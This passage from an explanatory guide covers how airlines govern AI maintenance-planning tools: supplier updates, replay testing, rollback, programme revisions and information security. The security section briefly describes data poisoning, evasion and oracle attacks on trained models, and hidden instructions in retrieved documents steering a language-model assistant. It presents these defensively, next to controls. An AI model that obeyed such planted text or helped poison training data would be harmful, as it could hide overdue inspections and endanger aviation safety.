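Workshop findings can shorten that wait because they show how worn each pump was when it was removed, even if it had not failed. The airline should also ask the workshop to report changes in parts or methods. A conference paper from October 2025, *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems*, proposes making drift detection and oversight of retraining part of aviation certification, which would suit a tool with a certificate. For a planning tool, the airline has to cover both in its own procedures.

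### Changing the model, the programme or the fleet

EASA warned in September that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates. The contract should therefore bar the supplier from updating the tool without notice and require it to keep the previous version available. Engineers can then run both versions on the same past cases and compare the outputs. If the outputs match on 2,910 of 3,000 cases, for example, the existing evidence still applies to those, and the engineers examine the other 90. They may find that the new version corrects 12 old errors and introduces 3 new ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on which tasks the new errors affect.

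After the replay, the new version should run beside the old one for a few weeks before planners use it, with full checking at first. The airline should not update the scheduler and the due-date checker on the same day, because a mistake shared by both could go undetected and engineers would struggle to tell which change caused a problem.

A revised maintenance programme can cause problems even if the software stays the same. Suppose a revision shortens the interval between leakage tests on the main hydraulic pumps from 1,000 flight hours to 800. If the tests are evenly spread, 16 of the fleet's 80 pumps will already be more than 800 hours past their last test when the revision takes effect. The airline has to know beforehand whether the revision allows time to catch up, and plan about 32 hours of extra work if it doesn't. It should load the new interval into the scheduler and the checker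 separately, compare both with the approved document, and test them with a pump that is between 800 and 1,000 hours past its last leakage test. The pump model may also need retesting if the manufacturer shortened the interval because pumps wear faster than expected.

When an airline adds a new aircraft type, the tool should go back to the replay stage. Liu and colleagues distinguished reusing a system's design from transferring what a model has learned, and found no evidence that learned scheduling ability transfers generally between tasks. A different pump is outside the pump model's operational domain. The scheduler also needs retesting on the existing fleet, because the new aircraft will compete with that fleet for hangars and licensed engineers.

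A tool that has a legal rule built in, such as how long to keep a record, may also need changing when that rule changes. EASA's *NPA 2025-12(B)* (2025), for example, contains 442 pages of proposed amendments to the European continuing-airworthiness regulation and its guidance.

### Returning to the earlier version

If the new version goes wrong, the airline should be able to go back the same day:

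1. Planners stop issuing plans from the new version.
2. The tool's owner restores the last accepted model, with its settings and instruction text.
3. Engineers load today's maintenance programme, work records and timetable, and run a short set of known cases.
4. The checker tests every plan that the faulty version produced, including those the hangar has already started.
5. The continuing airworthiness manager decides which aircraft must stay on the ground, and the safety manager decides what to report.

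The third step is easy to get wrong because restoring a backup that includes last month's data would also bring back the 1,000-hour interval that the programme no longer allows. The airline should store software and data separately so that it can roll back either one alone. The fourth step matters because restoring the old model corrects only future plans, and ten nights with a faulty version could leave 2,000 assignments to recheck.

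Sometimes the airline cannot return to an earlier version because the supplier has withdrawn it or changed the database format. The airline then needs the manual process that it timed before limited use began. Meissner and colleagues cite the airline association IATA as saying that operators must be able to opt out of any health-monitoring system and fall back on traditional scheduled tasks.

### Information security

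A security fault may also make the earlier version unsafe to restore. Regulation (EU) 2023/203 requires airlines, CAMOs and maintenance organisations to run an information-security management system. They must assess threats to aviation safety, including those that come through suppliers, and reduce unacceptable risks. They must also be able to detect, respond to and recover from incidents. If an incident or weakness may pose a significant risk to safety, they must notify their authority as soon as they know of it and normally send a report within 72 hours. An attack that hid an overdue inspection could also need an occurrence report, so the security and safety teams should agree in advance who sends which report.

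The regulation isn't specific to AI, but EASA's guidance describes three kinds of attack on trained models. In poisoning, the attacker alters the data a model learns from, for example by relabelling failed pumps as healthy before the next retraining. In evasion, the attacker makes small changes to the inputs that cause a large change in the output. In an oracle attack, the attacker sends the model many carefully chosen inputs and studies the outputs, often to prepare a poisoning or evasion attack. A language-model assistant is also vulnerable to text hidden in a document it retrieves, which can act as an instruction.

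Ordinary controls address much of this. The airline can limit who may change training records, compare them with the signed originals before each retraining, and keep the checker on a separate system with separate passwords. EASA notes that no protective measure has yet proved effective in all cases, so an AI application's protection may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology. It wants such systems to fail safely if attacked. For a scheduler, that could mean issuing no plan when the input data fail an integrity check.

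### Frequent updates or a frozen version

One argument for frequent updates is that protection degrades quickly. Updates also correct known errors and keep a model current as the fleet changes, and small changes are easier to test and reverse than a large one every two years. An airline that refuses updates could spend months using a tool with a fault the supplier has already fixed.

Freezing the version lets evidence accumulate. With monthly updates, the invented scheduler makes about 6,000 decisions per version, so even a clean record cannot support a claimed failure rate below about 1 in 2,000. A clean record over a year on one version could support a rate of about 1 in 24,000. Planners also get to know the weaknesses of a stable tool, and investigators can reproduce its decisions more easily.

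The case for freezing seems stronger for trained models and weak for almost everything else. Manuals, intervals and timetables have to be current every day. Security fixes should go in as soon as the airline has tested the updated tool on its known cases. Changes to a trained model can wait for a planned update, perhaps twice a year, unless an indicator shows that the model has become unreliable. Planners should then stop relying on it immediately, without waiting for the supplier to retrain it.

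This depends on the supplier releasing security fixes separately from new models. If a fix comes only bundled with a new model, the airline has to install it quickly, with no operating evidence for that model. Planners would then return to full checking that night, and the count of clean decisions would restart from zero.
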